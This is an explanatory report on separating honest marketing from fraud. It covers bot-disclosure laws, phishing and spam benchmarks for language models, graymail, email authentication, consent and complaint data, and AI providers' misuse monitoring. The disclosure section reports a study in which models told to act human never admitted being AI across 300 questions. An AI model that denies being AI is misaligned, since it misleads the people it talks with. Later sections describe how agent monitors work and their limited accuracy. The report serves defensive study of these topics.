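California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot online to mislead someone in the state about its artificial identity. But the ban applies only if whoever uses the bot also means to deceive that person about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. Clearly disclosing that the bot is a bot avoids liability. If everything Owen tells Dana about the product is true, Tallybrook has a good argument that it hasn't broken this law.

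Other laws are broader. Maine passed a law in 2025 requiring businesses to tell consumers about a chatbot if a reasonable person might take it for a human. Utah requires disclosure in consumer transactions when the customer clearly asks. The EU's AI Act scheduled its Article 50 to apply from August 2, 2026. The article requires companies that build conversational systems to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and it applies whether or not the product works.

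AI providers also have their own disclosure rules, but a customer who asks can't rely on a truthful answer. Gressel and colleagues told three models from 2024 and 2025 to act human, then asked each model five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. No model identified itself as AI in any of the 300 attempts. Newer models may behave differently.

Hiding the fact that a machine is doing the talking is a deception, but fraud requires a lie that matters to the other side's decision to hand over money or property. Dana is paying for software that matches invoices. If it works at the advertised price, she has what she paid for, though she might be annoyed to learn that Owen isn't a person. But if a man pays a dating service to talk to a woman and gets a chatbot, he may well have been defrauded even if he enjoyed every conversation, because human company was the product.

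Disclosure doesn't make a seller honest either. Helen Marsh could introduce herself as Countwell's AI assistant, comply with all of these bot laws, and still send Martin the link that steals his password. A worker in a scam compound can also truthfully say he is human while defrauding someone.

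## Classifying the text of marketing, spam and phishing

A week of conversation reveals more than a single email, but a mailbox provider usually has to judge a message before anyone answers it. It could have a language model read every incoming email. Heiding and colleagues put the cost at $3 to $9 per 1,000 emails with models from 2024, and prices have fallen since. In published tests, some models recognize phishing very well. But the tests contain little clearly honest marketing, so the results apply more to bank impersonators than to companies like Tallybrook.

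### Three classes instead of two

Most public collections of test emails have at most two classes, so marketing is grouped with either fraud or letters from colleagues. In *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2026) built PhishFuzzer, a collection that separates phishing, spam and valid mail. It starts from 3,300 seed emails. Volunteers supplied 300 from private and company inboxes, 100 for each class, and the other 3,000 came from older public collections.

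A language model then rewrote each seed six times, at three lengths from a few sentences to about 40. At each length, one version named well-known organizations and the other named invented ones. Each rewrite kept its seed's label. The seeds and rewrites total 23,100 emails.

Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro and the older, open Qwen-2.5-72B each classified all the emails twice, first from the subject and body alone, then also from the sender's address, links and attachment names.

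Toth and colleagues report the results mainly as F1 scores. F1 combines precision with recall, which is the share of the cases in a class that the classifier finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score runs from 0 to 1, and a classifier needs both high precision and high recall to come near 1.

| | Gemini, text only | Gemini, full data | Qwen, text only | Qwen, full data |
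|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for phishing | 0.939 | 0.958 | 0.893 | 0.917 |
| F1 for spam | 0.428 | 0.383 | 0.387 | 0.310 |
| Recall for spam | 28.7% | 24.7% | 25.1% | 19.1% |
| Phishing emails called valid | 33 | 13 | 1,190 | 882 |

Gemini was very good at detecting phishing but poor at detecting spam. Its spam score of 0.383 and recall of 24.7% imply a precision of about 85%. It was therefore usually right when it called an email spam, but it missed three quarters of the spam. From the text alone, it called 66% of the spam valid and about 6% phishing.

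The sender and link data improved the phishing scores but worsened the spam scores. One likely reason is that a real company's address makes an unwanted promotion look more legitimate.

For an honest business, the most important error is a valid email that the model labels as phishing. Gemini made 398 such errors when given only the text and 215 when given the full data. Judging by the published scores, the collection has about 7,700 valid emails, so Gemini's false-positive rate fell from about 5.2% to 2.8%. Qwen made only 29 such errors when given only the text, or 0.4%, but it missed about 15% of the phishing.

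Gemini's improvement may be partly due to how Toth and colleagues built the collection. The public emails lacked many details, so they used a model to generate the missing links and filenames. They instructed it to use only look-alike or made-up domains in phishing emails, but allowed it to use real companies' domains in spam and valid emails. A classifier that used this pattern would do better on this collection than against a fraudster like Countwell, which impersonates nobody in its email and sends from its own domain.

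The rewrites show how much the exact wording matters. Given only the text, Gemini correctly classified at least one of the seven versions of every valid email except two. Those two account for 14 of the 398 errors. An honest company might therefore avoid a false accusation by rephrasing its offer, but a criminal can also keep rephrasing a message until it passes.

Some of the labels were wrong too. With the full data, Gemini put one email labeled as phishing in the valid class. The researchers checked it and found that it was a genuine inquiry from a scientist at MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

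### Mail that recipients disagree about

A better model might make fewer mistakes about phishing, but it would still have trouble with spam because people disagree about what spam is. *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail* (Yih, McCann and Kołcz, 2007) studies the disputed messages, known as graymail. It cites a 2003 estimate that two thirds of email users liked receiving unsolicited offers from companies they had already dealt with, while one third called them spam. People also change their minds, and subscribers who tire of a newsletter often report it as spam instead of unsubscribing.

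Chang, Yih and McCann (2008), in *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail*, measured how much recipients disagree about whether a message is spam. Microsoft's email service Hotmail had more than 200,000 volunteers, and on any day it might ask a volunteer whether one message sent to them was spam or good. These labels are unusually informative because they come from the people who received the mail. The researchers used text fingerprints to find campaigns, or groups of at least five nearly identical messages, among about 2.7 million labeled messages from April and May 2007.

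They found 41,068 campaigns containing about 848,000 messages. Campaigns that everyone called spam accounted for 28.6% of the messages, and campaigns that everyone called good accounted for only 4.6%. The remaining two thirds belonged to campaigns with mixed labels.

Some of the mixed labels must be mistakes, and a single mistake is enough to give a large campaign mixed labels. Chang and colleagues therefore also used a stricter definition, counting a campaign as gray only if between 20% and 80% of its labels were "spam". Under this definition, graymail made up a quarter of campaign messages and 8.1% of all mail, compared with 21.2% of all mail under the looser definition. The true figure could be higher, because the sample was too small to detect many of the smaller campaigns.

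A filter that gives every copy of a message the same label will be wrong for some recipients whenever they disagree about whether the message is spam. If 20 people receive a newsletter and 3 call it spam, the filter makes the fewest errors by delivering all 20 copies, which is wrong for those 3 people. In the campaigns that met the stricter definition, at least a fifth of the recipients disagreed with the majority. Even the best possible filter of this kind would therefore have been wrong about at least 5% of all the campaign messages.

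Researchers can hide this problem by accident. Chang and colleagues replaced each email's label with the majority label for its campaign. Their filter improved only slightly when they did this to the training emails, but its measured performance rose much more when they did it to the test emails, although recipients would have been no happier with its decisions. PhishFuzzer also gives each email a single label, so some of the "spam" that Gemini called valid may be mail that many people wanted. Toth and colleagues acknowledge that classifying spam can be highly subjective, and give promotional emails and conference invitations as examples.

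A mailbox provider can partly solve the problem by learning each user's preferences. Chang and colleagues combined a score for the text with a score for the recipient, based on the share of their mail they had labeled as spam. Suppose that half of all mail is spam and that the text of a newsletter suggests a 60% chance that it is spam. The combined estimate is 86% for a user who labels 80% of their mail as spam and 27% for one who labels 20%, so the same newsletter can go to the first user's junk folder and the second user's inbox. At low false-positive rates, this method caught as much as 40% more of the spam in graymail. In *Hotmail rolls out features to help deal with gray mail* (2012), Microsoft likewise expected filtering to become more personalized, because bulk mail drew many complaints but was hard to classify.

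An AI provider that sees only Tallybrook's draft has no such record of the recipients' preferences. It could reasonably predict that most bakers won't want another sales email, but it would predict the same if Tallybrook were a fraud, so the prediction doesn't help distinguish marketing from fraud.

Researchers sometimes use "gray" in another sense, as *Shades of Gray* does, for emails that automated filters can't clearly classify. These aren't necessarily the emails that people are unsure about, and Yih and colleagues found that a filter's uncertainty was a poor guide to graymail. An uncertain score can also mean that a spammer has nearly fooled the filter. *Shades of Gray* cites a 2010 survey in which 57% of the people who had opened spam said they did so on purpose because they weren't sure what it was.

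The phishing label doesn't depend on the recipient's taste. Countwell's link leads to a copy of Martin's bank's login page, whether or not he knows it or wanted the email. It therefore makes sense to ask a model whether an email is fraudulent, as long as the evidence is in the message.

### Honest emails without urgency

Two recent tests leave out much of the honest mail that most resembles fraud. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) uses one of them, PhishNChips, to test AI email assistants that decide on their own whether to follow a link. Language models wrote all of its 1,000 phishing and 1,000 honest emails. The instructions for the honest emails forbade urgent language, requests for verification and prompts for passwords. More than 99% of these emails greet the recipient personally, and a similar share mention earlier dealings. The eight kinds of honest email include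 receipts, delivery notices and newsletter digests, but no sales offers to strangers.

In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) set similar rules for another test of email assistants. Their honest emails had to read like ordinary workplace messages, such as meeting reminders and project updates. One rule was "No urgency language combined with any kind of request", and another required the emails to be clearly distinguishable from phishing.

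Real marketing often breaks these rules. A florist who writes "Order by Thursday for delivery on Mother's Day" combines urgency with a request, and the deadline is real. Neither test could include that email. An assistant that blocked every urgent request would block the florist's email, but it would make no mistakes on the tests' honest emails if the generators followed their instructions.

The rules are understandable, because both tests are about protecting office workers, and researchers need labels they can trust. But neither test measures how often a model would flag a real sale announcement. That rate is probably higher than the rate for meeting reminders.

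| Test | Honest emails | Limits on urgency | Marketing among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhishFuzzer | Real mail and rewrites of it | None stated | Not counted separately |
| PhishNChips | Generated | No urgent language | Newsletter digests only |
| AgentPhishing | Generated workplace mail | No urgency with a request | None |
| Heiding and colleagues, main test | 18 from the researchers' inboxes | None | Not stated |

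In 98.4% of the honest emails in Litvak's test, the links led to the sender's own domain. Under one set of instructions, which told the assistants to rely mainly on whether the two domains matched, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini blocked only 3.8% of the honest emails and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast blocked 1.1%. Litvak then tried 100 honest emails whose links led elsewhere, such as to a shared document or a meeting tool. GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% of them and Grok blocked 89%.

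Tallybrook could fail this check, because its link may lead to the separate company that reads customers' bank accounts. Countwell could pass by putting its false login page on the domain it sends from. In the test, GPT-4o-mini caught 30% of the phishing emails that used this trick, compared with 94% of all phishing emails.

Even the easy honest emails caused many false alarms. When Litvak told the 11 models to put security first, they let through an average of 7% of the phishing but blocked 57% of the honest mail. When the instructions stressed efficiency, they let through 55% of the phishing and blocked 26% of the honest mail. A business's emails could therefore be blocked because another company changed a few sentences in its assistant's instructions.

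The rate of false reports also depends on the model. In one of Tan and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.6 reported 20 of 58 honest workplace emails, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reported only 2. Haiku still chose a safe action, such as reporting or ignoring, for 80 of the 82 phishing emails. This is encouraging, but 58 emails are too few to establish a precise rate, and none of them was a sales email.

### A perfect score on eighteen honest emails

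Heiding and colleagues measured how many people clicked on phishing and also tested models as detectors. In their main test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. GPT-4o did much worse, flagging two of the legitimate emails but only 15% of the AI-written phishing that the researchers had sent to volunteers.

Claude's result on phishing is impressive, but 18 legitimate emails are too few to show that false positives are rare. A detector that wrongly flags 15% of legitimate emails would still classify all 18 correctly about one time in 20. The researchers took the legitimate emails from their own inboxes and didn't report how many were marketing.

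An earlier test of 20 emails is more informative because it included five honest ones, which the paper calls "legitimate marketing emails". When the researchers asked Claude directly whether each email was suspicious, it classified all 20 correctly. A model from the French company Mistral produced many false alarms when asked the same way. The evidence that Claude can recognize honest marketing therefore consists of five emails, and the researchers may already have known the companies that sent them.

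Heiding and colleagues also write that only the sender's intentions separate a high-quality phishing email from a legitimate one. That seems to conflict with their finding that Claude detected every phishing email written by human experts. A likely explanation is that Claude could see the sender's address as well as the text, and it often gave the sender as its reason for suspicion. The emails to volunteers came from a custom domain the researchers had set up, which would look odd for a message from a well-known university.

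A fairer test would match each phishing email with an honest one of the same kind. The human experts' email invited people to join a research project, with a deadline and a limited number of places, and real researchers send such invitations to strangers too. If Claude had flagged the experts' email and cleared twenty genuine invitations, that would be good evidence that it could recognize the fraud and wasn't just suspicious of any unsolicited invitation with a deadline.

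### What a model can find in the text

Models are good at identifying what the sender of a message wants the recipient to do. Before expanding their collection, Toth and colleagues had five models label 99 emails by the action requested: follow a link, open an attachment, reply, or unknown. Each model labeled every email five times. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with the human experts on all five runs for 97 emails.

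This ability matters because some requests are suspicious in themselves. An honest company has little reason to ask a customer to send a password by email. A model can also detect when a message supposedly from a bank gives a reply address at a free email service, or when a supposed chief executive asks for gift cards. Impersonation is often detectable because the message has to name the person or company being impersonated, and the model may already have some information about them. A mismatch gives a person or a program something specific to check, though it isn't proof of fraud, as the honest emails with links to other domains show.

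Countwell's email, like Tallybrook's, invites the owner to connect a bank account through a link. It contains no impersonation and no request for a password. A model that judges the emails by this invitation should either flag both or clear both. A more capable model would do no better, because neither email can show whether the software exists.

A model could still help by listing the claims in each email instead of giving a verdict. Countwell's email mentions a company, a product, a free trial and a person called Helen Marsh. Someone with access to a company register, or a safe way to open the link, could check most of these details in a few minutes.

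## Evidence from outside the message

Telling Countwell from Tallybrook requires records outside their emails, such as company registers, consent lists, complaints and payments. Many of these records show only who sent a message or whether the recipient agreed to receive it, and a patient swindler can make both look legitimate.

### What sender authentication proves

Every email has two sender addresses. Mail servers use the envelope address among themselves, while the reader sees the address in the "From" line. The original email system let a sender put any address in either place. Länge, Ballreich and colleagues (2026), in *From Matrix to Metrics*, explain the three standards that now limit such forgery:

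- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework): a domain's owner publishes a list of servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks the list for the domain in the envelope address.
- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail): the sending server adds a digital signature, which the receiving server checks against a key that the domain's owner has published.
- **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance): the receiving server checks that the domain that passed SPF or DKIM matches the one in the "From" line. The owner also publishes a policy on whether to accept, quarantine or reject mail that fails.

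Suppose a criminal sends Martin an email that appears to come from his bank's domain. The criminal's server can pass SPF for a domain the criminal owns, but that domain doesn't match the bank's, so the email fails DMARC. If the bank's policy is "reject" and Martin's mailbox provider follows it, he never sees the email.

The criminal can get around this by registering a domain that looks like the bank's and setting up all three standards for it. Countwell sends from its own domain, so it passes legitimately without a look-alike. Herr and Levine write in *RFC 9989*, the current DMARC standard, that a pass shows only that the domain's owner authorized its use in that message and implies no judgment of the message or the owner. They add that DMARC doesn't address look-alike domains or misleading display names.

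In *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails*, Luo, Young and colleagues (2024) measured how often clean and phishing emails passed DMARC, using emails that had reached employees at thousands of organizations. In January 2020, 30.0% of clean emails passed, compared with 10.4% of phishing emails. A pass was therefore some evidence at the time that an email was clean. Not passing was very weak evidence of fraud, because 70% of clean emails didn't pass either. About one email in 9,200 that month was phishing, and even among emails that didn't pass, only about one in 7,200 was.

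A DMARC pass may be weaker evidence of honesty today. The security company Darktrace reports that 70% of the phishing emails it detected in 2025 passed DMARC. This figure and the earlier one come from different customers and detection methods, so they don't establish a trend. But an increase would make sense, because the large mailbox providers began to require authentication from bulk senders in 2024, and criminals also want their emails to reach the inbox.

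The requirement also prevents less impersonation than it could, because the providers accept the weakest DMARC policy, under which the receiving server takes no action when a message fails the check. Länge and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement of a million popular domains. About half had adopted DMARC, but fewer than 20% had a policy to quarantine or reject mail that fails.

Authentication is still useful because it ties each message to a domain, and a mailbox provider can then judge the domain by its earlier mail. A new domain has no earlier mail, whether it belongs to a fraudster or an honest company in its first month.

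### Registering businesses and campaigns

In many places, anyone can check the sender's name against a company register. Countwell would fail this check if it had never registered a company, but so would many honest sole traders. A swindler could also pass it by registering a company that does nothing.

US phone companies go further by asking what a business plans to send. Ricci (2026), a lawyer who writes about text-message rules, explains that their registration requirements aren't law but in practice control access to business texting. A business applies through its messaging provider to The Campaign Registry, a central database founded in 2020. According to Mondaq, the business supplies its legal name, tax number and website and describes the campaign. Twilio's *Campaign rejected* lists grounds for permanent rejection, including details that don't match business records, a company that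 appears to be invented, and sample messages that resemble known scams.

These checks would stop Countwell if it were careless, but with more care it could register a real company and submit a sample text about matching invoices that looked just like Tallybrook's. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the registry doesn't monitor or block campaigns itself, though phone companies and regulators can use its records to do so. An expert told the broadcaster that the systems were "actually pretty good", but this opinion isn't a measured error rate.

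Organizations in Singapore can send texts under a name instead of a phone number, and scammers used to use the names of trusted organizations. In March 2022, the country opened a voluntary registry of sender names. The telecom regulator, IMDA, reported that scams by text message fell 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022. Registration became mandatory on January 31, 2023, and texts from unregistered names now carry the label "Likely-SCAM". IMDA says cases fell by 70% over the next three months. The number of registered organizations grew from 198 in October 2022 to nearly 4,000 by December 2023.

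Two large falls, each soon after the registry changed, are fairly good evidence that it helped. But the falls can't be attributed entirely to the registry, because phone companies also began scanning texts for scams in 2022 and there was no comparison group.

It could prevent only a small share of scams, however, because text messages accounted for about 8% of Singapore's scam cases in 2022. The country still recorded 51,501 scam cases in 2024, according to The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026). The total fell to 37,308 in 2025, but cases in which scammers posed as government officials more than doubled.

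A registry of sender names would also miss most of the scam senders in a British study. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (Agarwal, Suarez-Tangil and Vasek, 2025) analyzed 1.35 million reports that customers of a large mobile network made between March and July 2024. About 92% of the senders of scam texts were ordinary phone numbers, mostly British ones. Scammers can buy SIM cards in the UK without an identity check, and half the numbers they used were still active after 48 days. A registry could have caught the few who sent texts under misspelled names, such as "santandar" for the bank Santander.

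Borrowed identities are also a problem for advertising platforms that verify their advertisers, since the documents that Cambodian scam compounds bought for up to $100 might pass their checks. Verification works best when an advertiser needs a new identity after every ban. An extra $100 per account could make a scam unprofitable if it earns $50 before the platform closes the account, but it hardly matters to a scam that takes thousands of dollars from a single victim.

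### Consent that someone bought or invented

A consent record usually lists a person's name and contact details, when and on which web page they consented, and the wording they agreed to. The sender keeps it, or buys it along with the contact list, so a mailbox or AI provider has to take the sender's word for it.

The trade in such records is large. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the marketing company Fluent of drawing people to its websites with false promises, such as a job interview with UPS or a $1,000 gift card. One click there supposedly gave consent to hear from dozens or hundreds of other companies. The FTC says Fluent sold more than 620 million telemarketing leads in two years. The proposed settlement banned Fluent from helping with robocalls and required it to pay $2.5 million, but allowed its job websites to collect leads for email marketing.

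In a complaint settled in 2024, the FTC alleged that a second company, Response Tree, ran more than 50 such sites and offered an average of 10,000 leads a day at its peak. It also alleged that many people who asked one of the sites for a mortgage quote never received one. According to GALA, a legal blog, the complaint accused the company of inventing some of the evidence by obtaining leads elsewhere and falsifying the data attached to them, so that they seemed to come from its own sites.

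Even a court may be unable to tell quickly whether a record is genuine. In a case described in National Law Review's *TOTAL MISFIRE* (2026), Bobby Morris sued CarShield, which had allegedly called him seven times in under an hour. The company produced a web form that he had supposedly filled in. Morris swore that he had never visited the site and that the internet address on the form pointed to CarShield. The judge declined to consider the form at that stage and warned both sides about false evidence, without deciding who was right.

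The US Federal Communications Commission adopted a rule that would have required separate consent for each seller's robocalls and automated texts. Morrison Foerster's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FCC’s TCPA One-to-One Consent Rule* explains that a federal appeals court struck it down in January 2025 because it went beyond the ordinary meaning of consent.

A test based on consent records could therefore favor the wrong company. Tallybrook would fail because it has no record for Dana, while Countwell could pass by buying a list of shop owners who once clicked on an offer of free business software. Confirmed sign-ups are harder to fake because each subscriber has to click a link in a first email before receiving any others. They are good evidence that people wanted the mail, but a swindler could collect them too.

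### Complaints, and the victims who don't make them

Complaints come from recipients, so the sender can't simply write them into its own records. Gmail calculates each sender's complaint rate daily. Google tells bulk senders to keep it below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. A rate above 0.1% makes their mail less likely to reach the inbox, and the effect grows with the rate. Senders above 0.3% also lose access to Google's help with delivery problems until they have stayed below that limit for seven days in a row.

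These percentages make sense for large senders but not for small ones:

| Messages in a day | Rate after one complaint | Complaints needed to reach 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.5% | 1 |
| 200 | 0.5% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3 |
| 5,000 | 0.02% | 15 |
| 200,000 | 0.0005% | 600 |

A small sender can exceed Gmail's 0.3% complaint limit by chance, because one complaint from 200 emails is a rate of 0.5%. If a shop sends 200 emails every working day and each recipient has a one in 2,000 chance of complaining, which is half of Gmail's target, the chance of at least one complaint on a given day is 1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The shop would therefore exceed the limit on about two days a month. A retailer that emailed 200,000 subscribers a day with the same average rate would expect about 100 complaints a day and would almost never reach the 600 that would put it at 0.3%.

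Google's published penalties apply to bulk senders, so a small shop may escape them. But anyone who used the same percentages to look for fraud among small senders would mostly flag those that exceeded them by chance. Calculating the percentages over a month would be fairer, though a scam can be over by then.

A high complaint rate also doesn't show what is wrong with the messages. The British reports came through 7726, a number to which phone users can forward suspicious texts. Agarwal and colleagues found 530,555 different texts among them and classed 40% as scams, 35% as spam and 1% as one-time passcodes. They couldn't classify the other 23%. If a phone company treated every reported text as fraud, it would be right about 40% to 64% of them, depending on how many of the unclassified texts were scams.

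Even that range depends on a rough method. The researchers identified some of the spam by keywords, including "STOP", "opt out" and "claim your prize", so a scam text that included an opt-out line or promised a nonexistent prize could be counted as spam. Their labels matched human judgments fairly well on a sample of 384 texts, so the broad picture is probably right. Some people may also have reported harmless texts by accident, because "delete" and "delete and report" were next to each other on the screen.

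Complaints are a weak sign of fraud mainly because the people a scammer deceives have no reason to complain at first. Suppose Tallybrook and Countwell each write to 5,000 shop owners, and in each case 25 accept the offer and 10 report the email as spam. Both companies have a complaint rate of 0.2%. The 25 people who gave Countwell their bank passwords think they have started a free trial. When they discover the theft, they will probably call the bank and may never report the email. Better deception can even lower the complaint rate, since people in the *Engineered Persuasion* survey reported fewer emails as the personal detail increased.

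### Where the link leads

A well-prepared Countwell could have an authenticated domain, a registered company, a purchased contact list and no more complaints than Tallybrook, but to steal Martin's password it would still need a page that collects it. If Countwell replaced the false login page with a legitimate one, it would pass the check, but the fraud would no longer work.

Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a text saying that the recipient has missed a delivery and should visit a web address to schedule another. A delivery company could send the same text, so the link is the only clue. No one can tell whether it leads to the company or to an imitation without following it.

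A mailbox provider or security company can open a message's links on an isolated computer when the message arrives. If a page copies a bank's login form but sends the password to an unrelated server, that is close to proof of deception. The check has to consider what the page does, because the address alone would count against Tallybrook. Many countries also publish lists of licensed financial firms, which would show that the service Tallybrook links to is licensed.

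Swindlers can defeat the check by showing a harmless page to any visitor that seems to be a scanner, changing the page after the message arrives, or hiding the address behind a link shortener. Agarwal and colleagues ran the links from the British reports through VirusTotal, which combines more than 70 security scanners, and 45% were flagged by at least one scanner. The unflagged links weren't all missed fraud, since many came from ordinary advertisements. But nobody could tell which of them were safe, so most ended up in the unclassified 23%.

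Many scams begin without a link. Of the texts that the researchers classed as scams, 78% had none. Some were "wrong number" greetings, and others warned of a bank transaction and gave a phone number to call. The 78% is probably too high, since a text with a link counted as a scam only if a scanner had flagged the link. If all the unclassified texts were scams, the share without links would be about half. Either way, a provider that relied on checking links would miss a lot of fraud until later in the conversation.

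### Servers and numbers with a record

Once someone has identified one fraud, a provider can look for other messages that use the same phone number, server or web page. Agarwal and colleagues found 183 senders that posed as both delivery companies and banks. An honest sender would rarely have a reason to do that, although the researchers suggest separate scammers may have used the same bulk-texting service. Another 490 phone numbers sent both "wrong number" texts and messages from a supposed son or daughter in trouble.

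This evidence is much weaker when honest businesses use the same equipment as fraudsters. Luo and colleagues traced more than 800,000 phishing emails from three months in 2020 and 2021 to the networks that sent them. Over a third came from highly reputable networks, including those of Amazon and Microsoft, which rent computers to millions of customers. Almost all the other mail from these networks was harmless, so blocking them would have stopped far more legitimate messages than phishing.

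A large share of the phishing came from networks that sent little else. Those networks were much safer to block, but the attackers kept changing networks, so a list of bad ones soon went out of date. Luo and colleagues therefore built a detector that kept updating each network's record. Over four and a half months of use at Barracuda, it found 3% to 5% more attacks than the existing detectors. That gain is useful on top of other evidence, but the detector depends on others to identify the first phishing emails from each network.

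### When the money moves

Banks and payment companies see the payment, the step that makes the scheme a fraud. If a customer thinks she is paying a law firm but the account belongs to an unrelated person, the mismatch is strong evidence that something is wrong. An account that takes in payments from many strangers and forwards the money within minutes is also strong evidence. The bank can sometimes stop such a payment, and this is the last chance to prevent the loss.

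Scammers can open an account in a fake company's name, or pay someone to lend them an ordinary one. They can also have the victim buy cryptocurrency first, so the bank sees only a transfer to a well-known exchange. A new honest business, like a new scam, gets its first payments from people who have never paid it before.

In Countwell's case, Martin doesn't make a payment himself. His bank sees someone log in from an unfamiliar device, add a new payee and send money to it. This would look suspicious even if the bank had never heard of Countwell, but the bank can't tell from it which email led to the theft. Someone has to ask Martin and pass his answer to his mailbox provider before the provider can protect the other shop owners.

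Refunds and disputed card payments appear later than spam complaints, but they are better evidence of deception because they come from people who paid and felt cheated. Still, a legitimate furniture shop that delivers late may also have many of them. A scam that allows small withdrawals at first can go weeks without any. Victims who paid by bank transfer or cryptocurrency usually can't reverse the payment as a card customer can, so the most damaging frauds may leave no refund record.

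An AI provider that receives a request for 10,000 emails can check the first two items in the table below using public records, ask for the consent records, and check any link in the draft. Other parties hold some of the remaining evidence, and the rest doesn't exist yet.

| Signal | What it indicates | Who has it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company register | Identity: a legal business exists | Anyone, in many countries | Before sending |
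| Domain's SPF and DMARC records | Identity: how the owner has set up the domain | Anyone | Before sending |
| SPF, DKIM and DMARC results | Identity: the domain's owner authorized the message | Mailbox provider | On arrival |
| Text-campaign registration | Identity, and the stated purpose | Messaging provider, phone companies | Before sending |
| Advertiser verification | Identity: who is paying for the ad | Advertising platform | Usually before the ad runs |
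| Consent record | Permission, if genuine | Sender or list seller | Before sending |
| Complaint rate | Unwanted mail, with or without permission | Mailbox provider, phone company | Hours or days after delivery |
| Link destination | Deception, if the page imitates someone or steals data | Mailbox provider, security company | On arrival, unless the page is hidden or changes |
| Server or number used in a known fraud | Deception, indirectly | Mailbox provider, phone company, hosting company | After someone identifies the first fraud |
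| Payment destination | Deception, if the account doesn't fit the story | Bank, payment company | During or after payment |
| Refunds and disputes | Deception or poor service | Card company, payment company | Often weeks after payment |

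## How AI providers look for campaigns

An AI provider sees a campaign earlier than a mailbox provider or a bank does. When Tallybrook asks a model for a sales email, the provider has the request, including any facts about Dana, and the draft. It also has data about the account, such as its age, payment card and the network it connects from. It usually can't see where Tallybrook got its contact list, whether anyone sent the emails, how many recipients complained or whether customers received working software.

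Criminals sometimes show the AI provider much more than their messages. Some users in the fake dating agency that OpenAI banned asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". Users in the Cambodian network that OpenAI reported in July 2026 kept records of workers' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines. A mailbox provider never sees this kind of office work, which is far better evidence of fraud than a sales pitch.

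A provider still sees only part of a campaign. OpenAI estimated that it had seen only a small portion of a fake job-applicant scheme it disrupted, and criminals can use different companies' models for different stages of a scam. A provider sees more when its model also sends the messages, because an agent that operates a customer's email program may have the contact list and the replies on its screen. Such an agent can also do more harm. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) reports that the company tested its computer-use tool before release and found that it could help people generate and distribute spam, so Anthropic prepared a way to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts.

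### From single requests to a report on the account

Anthropic first checks for violations during the conversation. It runs requests and replies through classifiers, which are models that each screen for one kind of violation. If a classifier flags a suspected attempt to generate spam, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer.

A check on one exchange can't detect harm that appears only in bulk. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user could be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. The team at Anthropic published its method for telling such cases apart in February 2025. It has four steps:

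1. A model summarizes each interaction. It reduces up to hundreds of thousands of tokens (pieces of text or images) to a few hundred, and records what the user wanted, what happened as a result and details such as the language.
2. A model then summarizes hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user. The resulting report lists the kinds of work the account does and any potential harms, and cites typical interactions.
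3. The model assigns a harm tier, following written guidance with examples of harmful behavior for each tier. It also has instructions to flag plainly harmful use that the guidance doesn't mention, and in this way it caught attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.
4. A member of staff reads the reports that the tiers mark for review. If a report seems to show a violation, the reviewer reads the cited interactions and a random sample of others before deciding on a warning or a ban.

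Staff compared a sample of the first-step summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, for deciding whether the use was harmful. If the accuracy rate were the same for an account with 300 interactions, about 12 of its summaries would be too inaccurate to rely on. Scattered errors would probably have little effect on the overall report, but a repeated misunderstanding of the customer's business could distort it.

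These figures don't cover the reports on whole accounts, which matter most for finding campaigns. Sumers and colleagues call those reports highly reliable and say they checked the harm tiers against human judgments, but give no numbers for either. An accurate summary can also repeat a lie. If Countwell falsely told the model that it sells accounting software, the summary would describe a software company.

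*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the CUAHarm benchmark and tested how well models monitor agents on tasks such as disabling a firewall. The monitors averaged only 77% accuracy. Hierarchical summarization improved this by up to 13%, but the researchers still considered monitoring unreliable.

Apart from activity by known testers, the worst misuse Anthropic's system had found was limited advertising spam on online marketplaces. That is mildly reassuring, but the tool had been available for only four months, and the finding can include only misuse that somebody noticed. More serious fraud has since appeared across Anthropic's services. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud their users.

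### Grouping conversations from many accounts

Hierarchical summarization usually examines one customer in depth, so it can miss a campaign that uses a hundred accounts for a few requests each. Anthropic's other tool, Clio, looks for similar conversations across customers. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues describe in *Clio*, a model first writes a short description of each conversation, such as its topic or task. Software turns the descriptions into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar, and sorts them into clusters. A model then gives each cluster a title and arranges the clusters from broad subjects down to narrow ones.

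In a test on almost 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the known mix of subjects with 94% accuracy. It costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations. For research on how people use Claude, Anthropic removes private details and discards clusters that come from only a few accounts. For safety work, it drops some of these protections so that authorized staff can trace a suspicious cluster back to its accounts.

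In one such cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on a single topic, though no single conversation broke the rules. After investigating, Anthropic concluded that automated accounts were working together to produce spam for search engines, and removed them. Clio groups messages by meaning, so it found several abuses that simple text matching would have missed.

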